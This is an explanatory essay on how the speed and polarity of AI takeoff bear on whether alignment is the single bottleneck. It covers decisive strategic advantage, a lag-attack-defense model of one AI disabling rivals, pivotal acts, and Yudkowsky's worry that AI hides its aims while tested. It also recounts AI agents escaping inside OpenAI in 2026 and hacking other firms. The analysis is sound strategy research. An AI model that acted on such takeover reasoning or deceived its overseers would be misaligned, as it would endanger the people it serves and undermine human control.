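# How the speed and polarity of AI takeoff affect whether AI safety has one bottleneck or many

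## What do takeoff speed, polarity and bottleneck mean?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Writers on AI safety have argued for well over a decade about how long this period will last and how many companies or governments will hold the strongest systems during it. The answers affect what people should work on now. Some researchers think a safe transition to advanced AI depends almost entirely on one technical problem, making AI systems try to do what their makers intend. Others think this is one of several problems, and that even if it were solved, states with obedient AI could still go to war, or whoever owned the best AI systems could rule permanently.

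Both camps agree that AI is dangerous but disagree about whether the world has one problem to solve or many. Much of the disagreement comes from different forecasts of the speed of takeoff and its polarity, meaning whether one actor or several will hold the most powerful AI. Someone who expects a takeoff of a few weeks, with a single developer far ahead, thinks little besides the workings of that developer's AI will have time to matter, while those who expect ten years and a dozen developers picture something closer to ordinary history, with rivals, accidents and treaties. Part of the disagreement is also about vocabulary, because authors have used the key terms in different senses.

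### Two clocks for takeoff

The older usage comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He measured takeoff speed by the time from when a machine reaches roughly human level to strong superintelligence, which he defined as "a level of intelligence vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal" (quoted in Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*). A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

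Bostrom also had a simple model of why takeoff might be fast, which Katja Grace sets out in *Superintelligence 6*, her reading guide to the chapter. The rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort going into improving it, divided by how hard it is to improve. At some point the AI itself supplies most of the effort. Each improvement then adds to the effort behind the next one, so growth speeds up unless the work gets harder at a matching pace. Rapid progress of this kind, with AI systems doing the research that improves AI, is usually called an intelligence explosion. Grace did not find Bostrom's argument for it convincing, and thought the weakest step was the claim that a project would soon drive most of its own improvement.

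Paul Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, defined takeoff speed by the growth of the world economy instead. By his definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, roughly the present rate, doubling takes more than two decades, so even a slow takeoff would be the fastest growth in history. Christiano expects a slow takeoff because people can usually build a worse version of a thing before the thing itself. Barnett noticed that the definition doesn't cover the possibility that world output never doubles within a single year. He calls that case "no takeoff", and it is compatible with superintelligent machines.

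In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate takeoff, the speed at which AI's abilities improve, from diffusion, the speed at which those abilities change the economy. They point out that these speeds can differ if rapid gains happen inside laboratories before anyone deploys the results. A laboratory could go from human-level to vastly superhuman AI in a few months while factories, hospitals and tax offices ran much as before.

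Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, describes how such a split could occur in either direction. In one scenario, a government requisitions the country's major computing centers and scales existing designs up to a human-level AI. The AI costs $10,000 per hour of thought, far too much to replace ordinary workers, but it is clever enough to neutralize the people who might have stopped it. World output later doubles over four years before it doubles in one. This takeoff would be slow by Christiano's test, although humanity lost control of events near the start. In the other scenario, AI improves publicly over several years, with plenty of warnings, but new products take years to spread. When they do, growth jumps from 3% a year to 300% without a period of growth around 30%, so the takeoff is fast by the same test.

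These stories are invented, and they show only that the two measures can diverge. Kokotajlo adds a historical parallel. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, yet growth in world output did not pick up much until around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on this parallel, but it supports his main point that people can lose the power to change the outcome well before economists see anything unusual. For safety, the important date is when people lose that power, which is a good reason to define takeoff by ability and treat the economy separately.

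Even among definitions based on ability, the length of a takeoff depends on where the measurement starts. In his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, Tom Davidson measures from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100%. His median estimate is about three years, and he expects superintelligence less than a year after that. Bostrom measures from human level, so the same forecast is a takeoff of about three years by Davidson's definition and under a year by Bostrom's.

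Bostrom's labels also don't fit the present dispute very well. Of the camps that Sarma and colleagues describe, one expects the climb from human level to take weeks or months and the other expects it to take years. Most of that range falls inside Bostrom's "moderate" category. From here on, a fast takeoff takes days to months and a slow takeoff takes years or more, both measured by the AI's ability.

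### Speed is different from jumps

"Fast" and "discontinuous" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. A discontinuity is an advance that puts some measure of progress well above what people would have expected from past progress. Grace, whose definition Barnett quotes, measures its size by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. In Barnett's "continuous takeoff", powerful AI arrives roughly in line with the past trend.

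A continuous takeoff can be very fast. Scott Alexander, in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimeter away. Davidson forecasts a takeoff that is both fast and continuous. A takeoff can also be discontinuous but slow, if one surprising breakthrough brings ten years of progress and a long plateau follows. A jump deprives safety researchers of the slightly weaker system on which they could have tested their methods, while a fast continuous takeoff leaves them that system but very little time to learn from it.

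Barnett concedes that continuity has a weakness as a concept, because it depends on which stretch of the past one extrapolates. Technology advanced much faster between 1800 and 1900 than in the century before, so a careful forecaster in 1800 who extrapolated from the previous century would have called the Industrial Revolution a discontinuity, though one who took a longer view of history might not have.

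### Who is in front, and by how much

In their draft paper *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein call an outcome unipolar if a single superintelligence shapes the future and multipolar if several do, whether by cooperating or by fighting. They count AI systems, but for the question of bottlenecks it is more useful to count the actors who control those systems, for a reason Katja Grace mentions in passing in *Superintelligence 7* (2014). The copies of one AI could together outperform the rest of humanity and still work for thousands of different customers. That world would be multipolar because many actors would hold power, even though the copies shared one design.

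A decisive strategic advantage, a term Bostrom introduced, is a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for one actor to achieve complete world domination. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the emphasis in the current debate is on durability, meaning that a developer turns a temporary lead in AI into a military or economic one and, past some point, can hold it indefinitely. The same paper quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of mere months could be decisive during an intelligence explosion. Having the lead is not enough by itself, since a company may have the best model in the world for years and still be unable to dictate anything to a government.

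Discussions of takeoff often combine speed and polarity. The abstract of Christiano's essay contrasts a breakthrough within a small group with an acceleration spread across the broader economy or a large firm, which links a faster takeoff to fewer actors. Kokotajlo makes multipolarity one of five features that define a slow takeoff, along with others such as early warning failures and widespread alarm about AI. He has his reasons, but this definition assumes a link between speed and polarity that needs an argument.

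Not all positions fit the package. By Barnett's account, the economist Robin Hanson expects AI to make the economy double on a timescale of months, but expects no project to outstrip the rest of the world. A wiki table, *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, lists Kokotajlo as expecting a single project to gain a decisive advantage by widening a small lead, without any discontinuity. Whether speed tends to produce a single leader is therefore an open factual question.

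### Obedience and good values

"Alignment" has a narrow sense and a wide one. Christiano gave the narrow one in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, as the property that "your AI is trying to do what you want it to do". This definition covers the AI's aims but not its competence, so an aligned AI can misjudge its owner's wishes or do the job badly. It also doesn't specify who "you" are, so an AI that faithfully plans a coup for a general is aligned with the general.

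The wide sense requires more. The survey *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025) distinguishes four levels: instructions, intentions, preferences and values. Only the values level requires the AI to tell right from wrong, and an AI can succeed at following instructions without reaching it. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) explains why, using the standard method for teaching a model to follow instructions, which is to train it to reproduce example answers word by word. This training rewards only a close match to the example, so it can teach a model to write either a helpful tutorial or a deceptive phishing email.

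The number of problems depends on which sense of alignment is used. If alignment means having good values, the wide sense, then an aligned AI would refuse to plan a coup for its owner, and the danger from the owner is part of the alignment problem. That danger is a separate problem if alignment means serving the developer or user, the narrow sense. Some people who call alignment the whole problem may be using the wide sense. The post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* uses the narrow sense and predicts that people who solve alignment will use it to build AI that follows human orders. In a slow takeoff, such systems would spread to rival owners, who would have strong reasons to attack first. The narrow sense is better for comparing the two camps because it separates what an AI does for its owner from what the owner does to everyone else.

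### Counting the problems

A necessary condition, here, is something without which the transition to advanced AI does not go well. Take four of them. *Alignment* holds if the strongest systems try to do what their developers or users intend. *Defense* holds if people with safe AI can withstand those who attack with dangerous AI. *Coordination* holds if the leading actors avoid a ruinous race or war, and *shared power* if no small group uses AI to rule the rest. If a good outcome requires all four and nothing else, then

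P(good outcome) = P(alignment) × P(defense, given alignment) × P(coordination, given the first two) × P(shared power, given the first three).

The conditions depend on one another, so each factor is the chance that a condition holds given that the earlier ones hold. For example, defense is more likely if alignment has worked, since the defenders can then trust their own AI. If the list leaves out a condition, the product will be too high.

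If one factor rises by a small amount while the others stay fixed, the product rises by that amount times the product of the other factors. The gain from improving a condition is therefore inversely proportional to its chance. If one condition is a third as likely as another, the same increase in its chance raises the product three times as much. Improving the least likely condition always gives the largest gain, but that condition is a *bottleneck* only if the gain is far larger than for any other, which requires its chance to be far below the rest.

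Two hypothetical cases with invented numbers illustrate the difference. Each gain is how much the chance of a good outcome rises when the chance of one condition rises by 0.1.

| Condition | Fast, unipolar: chance | Gain | Slow, multipolar: chance | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0.2 | 0.073 | 0.7 | 0.025 |
| Defense | 0.9 | 0.016 | 0.6 | 0.029 |
| Coordination | 0.9 | 0.016 | 0.6 | 0.029 |
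| Shared power | 0.9 | 0.016 | 0.7 | 0.025 |
| All four | 0.146 | | 0.176 | |

In the fast case, a step on alignment raises the chance of a good outcome four and a half times as much as a step on any other condition. Making alignment certain would raise that chance from 0.146 to 0.729, while making the other three conditions certain would raise it only to 0.2. In the slow case, a step on any condition adds between 0.025 and 0.029, so none dominates, and making alignment certain would raise the chance only to 0.252. The two totals in the bottom row are close, so two people could be almost equally pessimistic about the future and still want to work on quite different things.

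Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein remark that the chance of a safe unipolar outcome is roughly the chance that the one AI is aligned, which fits the fast case. They find multipolar outcomes harder to summarize. Suppose each new AI has a one-in-ten chance of sharing humanity's values. If a single AI wins, humanity's chance of safety is roughly one in ten, but in a large population about a tenth of the systems will be on humanity's side, which may or may not be enough to protect it. So the alignment condition in the slow case is a threshold, that enough of the strong systems are aligned, and the single figure of 0.7 does not show how many that is.

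The model is also limited because it holds the other factors fixed, when work on one condition can change another. A cheap and reliable method for making AI obedient would raise the first factor, but it would also make obedient AI available to people who want to rule, which could lower the last.

The 0.9 for shared power in the fast case is the entry most open to challenge, because if one actor holds all the strongest AI, everyone else might lose their share of power. If that entry is 0.3 instead, raising alignment by 0.1 gains 0.024, while raising shared power by 0.1 gains 0.016. Alignment still comes first, but its gain is now 1.5 times as large, down from 4.5 times. The one-bottleneck view therefore requires both low odds of solving alignment and some reason to trust whoever controls the aligned AI.

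## Does a fast takeoff lead to a single dominant developer?

The online essay *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* gives the usual reason for associating a fast takeoff with one leader and a slow takeoff with several. In a fast takeoff, the first project gains technologies that would otherwise be decades or centuries away while its rivals are still near human level. In a slow takeoff, several projects advance at the same time and none gets far ahead. But a forecast of speed is not enough to forecast polarity, because a lead in ability produces a single dominant actor only if that actor can use it to disable the others in time, which depends on other things besides the length of the takeoff.

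### Bostrom's argument from the lag

Bostrom compared the lag between the first and second projects with the length of the takeoff. According to Grace's summary of his chapter, the lag in past technology races ran from a few months to a few years. If the lag is three months, a one-week takeoff gives the leader a superintelligence for almost three months before the second project's takeoff begins, while in a ten-year takeoff both projects are taking off at the same time for nearly the whole period.

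A rival's lag can matter even if it is shorter than the takeoff, provided progress speeds up along the way. In Bostrom's example, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote, takeoff lasts a year and the rival starts six months after the leader. Each AI needs nine months to reach the crossover, the point at which it does most of the work of improving itself, and only three more to reach strong superintelligence. When the leader gets there, its rival is still three months short of the crossover. Bostrom concluded that the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage.

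Christiano disagreed in a note he contributed to Grace's reading guide in 2014. He argued that the rest of the world usually overtakes a small group with a better technology because it does so much more research. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. By the same arithmetic, a team with $100 billion would need only a hundredfold increase, and AI budgets have grown a great deal since 2014. Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability could bring a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world, but he thought such changes were unlikely.

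### The lag-attack-defense model

Bostrom's example goes straight from a gap in ability to domination. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model the step in between, the attack. They imagine two power-seeking AI systems, of which the first wants to disable the second and the second wants to protect itself. An attack is any action that permanently disempowers a rival with no defense in place, and a finished defense always holds. The model has four lengths of time:

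- Takeoff time, *T*, runs from when a system comes into existence until it is free to act and able to carry out an attack or a defense. This takeoff can end well before superintelligence, unlike Bostrom's.
- Lag, *L*, is the time between the start of the first system's takeoff and the start of the second's.
- Attack time, *A*, is how long it takes to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defense time, *D*, is how long it takes to plan and put in place a defense.

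Start the clock when the first system's takeoff begins. That system can strike at time T + A. The second system starts L later, so its defense is ready at L + T + D. The first system wins if it strikes before then:

T + A < L + T + D, which simplifies to A < L + D.

This condition is met if the lag is longer than the attack time, because the leader then strikes before its rival has finished its takeoff. It is also met if defense takes longer than attack, however short the lag is. The second system survives only if the lag plus the time it needs to prepare its defense is shorter than the time the leader needs to prepare its attack.

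Nobody knows the true lag, attack time or defense time, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat each as normally distributed and calculate the chance that the leader wins. They give two examples, with standard deviations in brackets. The unit could be days.

| Lag | Attack time | Defense time | Chance of a unipolar outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (3) | 6 (1) | 3 (1) | about 1 |
| 15 (3) | 30 (3) | 3 (1) | about 0.003 |

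In the first example, the leader strikes an average of 57 days before its rival's defense is ready, with a standard deviation of only about 3.3 days. In the second, the leader strikes an average of 12 days too late, with a standard deviation of about 4.4 days, so it wins only if the margin shifts nearly three standard deviations in its favor. These inputs are illustrative, and the model is tentative. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein posted it as a draft to gather comments, and it does not seem to have appeared in a journal since.

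Takeoff time drops out of the inequality because both systems go through a takeoff of the same length. If takeoff lasts five years instead of a month, the attack and the defense both come later by the same amount, so their order doesn't change. For a given lag, attack time and defense time, a slow takeoff is therefore as likely to end with one winner as a fast one.

This result depends on the two takeoffs being equally long. They might not be, for example because an alignment tax could leave safer systems slightly less capable, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention. Any extra takeoff time for the second system adds to its lag. If its takeoff is 10% longer than the leader's, the lag grows by three days when the leader's takeoff lasts one month, but by six months when it lasts five years. Such differences would make a slow takeoff better for the leader, contrary to the usual view that a fast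 takeoff favors a single dominant developer.

The assumption that a finished defense holds against an attacker of any strength is more doubtful. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligence faces a system that has not reached the crossover, and it is hard to believe that the weaker system is safe just because it finished preparing in time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the course of the takeoff does affect polarity if the chance of a successful attack depends on relative ability.

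More competitors make a single winner less likely. The leader has to beat every rival, so the inequality must hold for each of them. Dividing its resources among several attacks also makes each attack slower. If the leader had a 90% chance of beating each of five rivals, and these chances were independent, its chance of beating all five would be about 59%. A crowded field also tends to have shorter lags between developers.

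Uncertainty about who leads has a similar effect. A system that is behind can win by attacking only if L + A < D, which is much harder to satisfy. Suppose a system knows that the gap is six months but thinks it is equally likely to be ahead or behind. If it is behind, its attack will succeed only if the other side's defense takes more than six months longer than the attack, and the other side may strike first. Defending is therefore more attractive to this system than to one that is confident it leads. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein still expect a system that knows it is ahead to attack in most cases, unless failure carries a heavy penalty. They also assume that the systems don't bargain. If trade were valuable enough for the leader to honor an agreement, several systems could survive even where an attack would have succeeded.

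### How speed can matter after all

When AI progress is faster, the same lag in time means a larger gap in ability. One measure of the gap is effective compute, the computing power that goes into an AI system adjusted for improvements in software. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) cites an estimate that effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, a leader has about 1.8 times the effective compute of a rival three months behind (10 to the power of one quarter). If growth rose to a thousandfold a year, the leader would have about 5.6 times as much as that rival.

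Neither gap is obviously decisive. According to Davidson and colleagues, a thousandfold increase in effective compute has recently produced an improvement in ability as large as the one between the language models GPT-3 and GPT-4. If that relationship continues, a gap of 5.6 times corresponds to a quarter of such an improvement, and a gap of 1.8 times to about a twelfth. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues more generally that very advanced AI might overwhelm competitors who have today's systems without giving the same advantage over competitors only slightly behind.

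Speed can also help the leader without widening the gap. In the second example in the table, counting from the end of the leader's takeoff, the attack is ready on day 30 and the rival's defense on day 18, so the rival is safe. Now suppose that more capable AI lets both sides work twice as fast, while the lag stays at 15 days. The attack is ready on day 15 and the defense on day 16.5, so the leader wins. Both sides sped up equally, but the same head start matters more when the work takes less time.

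This can happen only if more intelligence can speed up the attack. If 20 of the 30 days were physical work that more intelligence couldn't shorten, doubling the speed of the rest would only shorten the attack to 25 days, and the rival would be safe again. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that such limits are common, because observation alone leaves many hypotheses about the physical world open, and even a superintelligence would have to build apparatus and run experiments, which takes time. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* adds that a new weapon may need a great deal of energy, may fail when soldiers first try it, and has to fit into existing forces. A cyberattack involves much less of this work than a fleet of drones, so a three-month lead might be enough for a cyberattack but useless for a drone attack.

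Aschenbrenner bases his confidence that a short lead would be decisive partly on the 1991 Gulf War. In *the free world must prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he compares a lead of one to three years on superintelligence to the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq. With better sensors, guided munitions and early stealth aircraft, the coalition destroyed more than 3,000 tanks and lost 31. This shows that a moderate technological advantage can decide a war between armies. But the coalition had already built and deployed its weapons, while an AI developer with a new model would still have to do so, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

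Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace think nuclear weapons matter most to this question. In a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, they argue that AI can't give any country total dominance while its opponents can still retaliate after a first strike. An attack that leaves the opponents' submarines and missiles working therefore isn't decisive, however quickly the leading country prepares it.

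Rivals might also act before the leader is ready. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines a forecast by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that great powers will use cyberattacks, or even physical strikes, to keep one another from racing to superintelligence. A slower takeoff gives them more time to do so, which the lag-attack-defense model leaves out. Other governments would have three years to sabotage a data center in a three-year takeoff, but may not even notice a three-week one. They might also miss a longer takeoff, because outsiders can see little of what happens inside a laboratory until it deploys the results, as Sarma and colleagues point out.

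### One leader in a slow takeoff

When the leader and its rivals both work faster, the leader benefits only if the time lag between them doesn't shrink as well. Daniel Kokotajlo and Christiano disagreed about whether it would. Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's picture of a gradual takeoff that resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times faster. He argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that one project might still gain the ability to take over the world, and put the chance at 30% or more.

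Kokotajlo thought that a lead of 30 years was enough to conquer the world in the industrial era, and he imagined the Germany of 1939 fighting the whole world of 1910. One reader objected that Germany's tanks would have run out of fuel. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between three years and about four months should be enough. A project could build such a lead by using everything that others made public while keeping its own discoveries secret, so it wouldn't need to invent more than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo didn't expect spies to close the gap quickly, because the Soviet Union had agents inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb.

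Christiano's main objection was that a project that hoards its technology will fall behind those that sell access to it. Sales bring in money for more research and more computers. Kokotajlo had pointed out that AI companies can run for years on investors' money, but he came to see a difficulty with this. If AI makes the whole economy grow very fast, investors who could afford the leading project one year will be relatively poor a few years later unless they share in the growth.

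A company can avoid part of this choice by selling the use of its AI while keeping the workings secret, much as Google does with its search engine. Kokotajlo's own answer was that a state could let the public AI economy boom, tax it, and spend the revenue on a secret project. The project's budget would then grow with the economy even though it sold nothing. Christiano had already agreed that a major power might pull ahead and win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated, but he doubted that a company could do the same.

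In early 2021, Kokotajlo described the argument's main flaw, which neither of them had noticed, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If a project has 100 secret ideas and its rivals make 50 discoveries a year, it is two years ahead. If general progress speeds up and the rivals make 500 discoveries a year, the same 100 ideas put it about ten weeks ahead.

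Kokotajlo compared AI projects that keep all their ideas to themselves to two identical cars speeding up on a highway ramp. If one enters three seconds after the other, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If nine-tenths of the leader's new ideas instead come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, and the lead in seconds shrinks greatly. Keeping a three-year lead through a slow takeoff would then be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years during the twentieth century.

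The lead that a project needs also shrinks as progress speeds up, so the outcome depends on whether it shrinks faster than the lead the project has. When projects share nothing, the leader's head start stays the same length while the one it needs gets shorter, so even a slow takeoff can end with one dominant actor. When most progress is public, the two shrink together and the leader gains little. Kokotajlo guessed that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of a lead. He also thought it could take over its government through lobbying and activism, without having to defeat an army. His retraction therefore weakens the case for a single leader in a slow takeoff mainly where research is spread out. It does little to weaken the case that a rich state with a secret project could become dominant.

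### Several powers in a fast takeoff

Several actors can remain in competition after a very fast takeoff if the others catch up before the leader attacks. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if well-resourced rivals can steal a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, no developer is likely to keep a huge advantage for long, provided the thieves know how to use and improve what they take. Bostrom thought that even a rival watching the leader closely would need time to switch to the better approach, but a rival that steals the model has much less to reproduce than one that steals only the idea. Theft cuts the lag to almost nothing, though this protects the rival only if it can prepare a defense faster than the leader can prepare an attack.

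Progress may also run into a ceiling. Davidson and colleagues estimate that better software alone could raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion, before it reaches physical limits. They also think that, at the theoretical extreme, effective compute might double every day or so. At one doubling a day, a project would reach the software ceiling in about 40 days. A second project that started 90 days later with the same computers would reach it on day 130. The leader would be a trillion times ahead between day 40 and day 90, but the two would be level from day 130 unless the leader had disabled the other by then. Whether the lead lasts therefore depends on how long such an attack takes.

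*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) questions whether even the first superintelligence would dominate. It cites the early Cold War, when the United States had nuclear weapons before the Soviet Union but its lead was too small to make it dominant. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* discusses the same case but puts more emphasis on the choices American leaders made. Some senior officers wanted a preventive war while the advantage lasted, but President Eisenhower balked at how many people it would kill. The case therefore can't show whether the lead was too small or the leaders were unwilling to use it. Such restraint would matter if people controlled the leading AI, but nobody could count on it from an AI that pursued power for itself.

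### Software, chips and factories

Pairing speed with polarity has some basis, because both depend on what drives the intelligence explosion. Davidson and colleagues describe three loops through which AI could improve AI: writing better software, designing better chips, and using robots to build more chips. They expect AI to automate these in that order, and they distinguish three types of explosion by how many loops are needed to keep progress accelerating.

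| Type of explosion | What AI automates | Longest delay in the loop | Chance that progress accelerates | Who would hold power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Training a new model: about 3 months | about 50% | Owners of existing chips and the best algorithms, most likely in the United States; possibly one company |
| AI-technology | AI research and chip design | Producing a new stock of chips: many months | about 75% | The same owners, plus suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
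| Full-stack | All of this, plus building and running chip factories | Building factories: years | about 90% | Many countries, including China and the Gulf states |

Progress accelerates if doubling research effort more than doubles output, since each doubling then comes sooner than the last. For software, they use an estimate of 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of effort, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which is why they give only even odds. The percentages are rough and leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles.

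A software explosion would be the most sudden, and it needs only things that a single company can own. A full-stack explosion would be slower because it needs mines, power stations and factories, which have many owners. Fast takeoffs therefore tend to be unipolar, though speed need not be the cause. Even a software explosion could have several leaders if a few companies had good algorithms and similar numbers of chips. Davidson and colleagues expect power to end up in one country or company only if the explosion is large enough for the leader to pull very far ahead.

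They also sketch a "bumpy" scenario, in which a rapid software explosion stalls after about three orders of magnitude until more chips and factories are built. The leader gains one jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and others have time to catch up during the stall. In their gradual scenario, software and chip design aren't enough for acceleration. Progress continues for a while at about the pace of 2020 to 2024, then becomes extremely fast once robots are building the factories. By then the explosion depends on industry in many countries, so very fast progress could still be multipolar. The leaders would need one another's minerals, machines and energy, unless one of them controlled a step that the others couldn't replace.

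## Why would a fast takeoff with one leader make technical alignment the bottleneck?

If takeoff is fast and one developer is far ahead, it can seem that technical alignment is the only problem people need to solve. No rival would have an AI strong enough to attack with, and a superintelligence on humanity's side could deal with the remaining problems. On this "all or nothing" view, either people fail to align AI and humanity permanently loses power, or they succeed and use AI to solve all their other problems. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe the view as common among people who expect superintelligence, but they reject it.

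The argument has four premises. Each affects the four conditions for a good outcome (alignment, defense, coordination and shared power) in a different way.

1. *The first very capable system decides the outcome.* Only that system has to be aligned, whereas in a world of many strong systems enough of them would have to be.
2. *Nobody has time to learn from failures during the takeoff, so the method must exist beforehand.* This takes no condition off the list. It makes alignment less likely, and so the weakest of the four.
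3. *Rivals cannot interfere afterwards.* Defense drops out because nobody is left to attack with dangerous AI, and coordination drops out because nobody is left to race or fight.
4. *An aligned superintelligence can solve the remaining problems.* Shared power drops out, along with anything the list forgot, such as the rights of digital minds.

If all four premises always held, the chance of a good outcome would equal the chance of alignment. Raising the chance of alignment from 0.2, the invented figure used earlier, to 0.3 would raise the chance of a good outcome by the same amount, and work on anything else would add nothing. For the reasons in the previous section, a fast takeoff may not produce one decisive system. Even if it does, the other premises could fail.

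### One critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the best-known version of the argument in 2022, in a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He would accept a powerful AI that could carry out one world-changing task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he thinks developers are not on course to achieve even that.

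Engineers usually solve difficult problems by trial and error. AI developers can do this with weak systems, but the first time they run a system capable of killing everyone, a serious mistake leaves nobody to correct it. Yudkowsky calls this the first critical try. He thinks alignment is possible, and that researchers could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that turned out to work.

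Practice on weaker systems would help if its lessons carried over to stronger ones, but Yudkowsky expects many of them not to, because some problems appear only once a system is very capable. One is that an AI may behave well to deceive its developers. With no other information, he guesses that about half of alignment problems appear before this one as AI gets stronger. The rest would then first appear when an AI may already be hiding its aims. Even if that guess is wrong, such an AI would be hard to test. MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to the organization's views, compares testing it to trying to find out whether someone would abuse power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching.

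Takeoff speed matters less to this version than it first appears. Yudkowsky treats the shortages of time and retries as separate difficulties, and thinks either alone would be extremely dangerous. A slow takeoff gives developers more time, but they still get only one try at running a system that could defeat them. Anyone who shares his doubt that practice would teach the right lessons will therefore think alignment is unlikely at any speed. Speed matters more to people who think practice would teach those lessons, since a takeoff of a few weeks leaves almost no time for it.

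Developers have recently had some failures to learn from. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, recount how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, reached the internet and by July were hacking other companies. Humanity survived, and investigators could study the events. But OpenAI did not describe them publicly until the end of July, and the public learned in August that they had been much worse than that account implied. In a three-week takeoff, the fuller account would have arrived after the takeoff was over. Developers also can't tell from these incidents whether a fix that works on these agents would work on a system strong enough to take over.

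### The pivotal act

Yudkowsky thinks that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to do so too. His solution is a pivotal act, a single large action, carried out with an aligned AI, that stops others from building dangerous AI. His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He doesn't recommend doing this, but uses it as an example of an act that takes slightly more power than a pivotal act would need.

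So in his version the leader has to make the third premise true, by force if necessary. This also makes alignment harder. An AI too weak to be dangerous might be easy to make safe, but it couldn't stop a careless competitor from destroying the world six months later, and one strong enough to stop every competitor could also kill everyone if its aims were wrong. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody can find a pivotal act that a safely weak AI could perform, so the leader must get a dangerous system right on the first try.

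MIRI no longer spends most of its effort looking for a way to do this. According to MIRI (2025), technical research was its main focus from 2000 to about 2022, after which it turned to warning the public. Its leading researchers put the chance of human extinction at over 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. They also reject the idea that the right people should build superintelligence before the wrong people do. MIRI believes that whoever builds it with anything like present methods won't control it and will die along with everyone else. MIRI (2026) repeated in May that catastrophe was the most likely outcome if anyone built superhuman AI with those methods.

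MIRI wants a worldwide halt. As a first step, it proposes an "off switch", under which governments would track the relevant chips, confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites and agree on who can order a shutdown. Someone can consistently believe that alignment is the bottleneck and still work on a halt, because nobody may know how to improve alignment in time, even if improving it would help most. But the four premises leave out this kind of coordination, because they describe what happens once the takeoff has started. If governments could stop the takeoff before it began, coordination would keep people alive while researchers looked for an alignment method.

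### Critch's case against planning one

Andrew Critch thinks that planning a pivotal act does harm long before anyone could carry it out. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Critch (2022) considers a developer that plans to shut down all other AI projects by force, through hacking, tiny robots that destroy hardware, media campaigns or threats. It would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as opponents. Other institutions would stop cooperating with it, and as it grew, its own staff would start to distrust one another. People who left would tell competitors about the plan, and those competitors would then fear for their property and physical safety. Critch expects them to race harder and take more risks as a result. If the developer did get a powerful AI, it would feel pressure to act before anyone could stop it.

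Critch also disputes the argument that the first developer should use its AI to destroy everyone else's hardware. He agrees that AI could cause human extinction, and that even if the first developer's AI is safe, some other project will probably build an unsafe one eventually if the world lets it. But he thinks that before the company can destroy the hardware, it will probably have built other surprising things. It can show these to influential outsiders who had not believed them possible, and those outsiders can help regulate the technology. Critch does want humanity to have ways of disabling AI hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse weapons, but he doesn't want AI companies to be the ones planning to build them.

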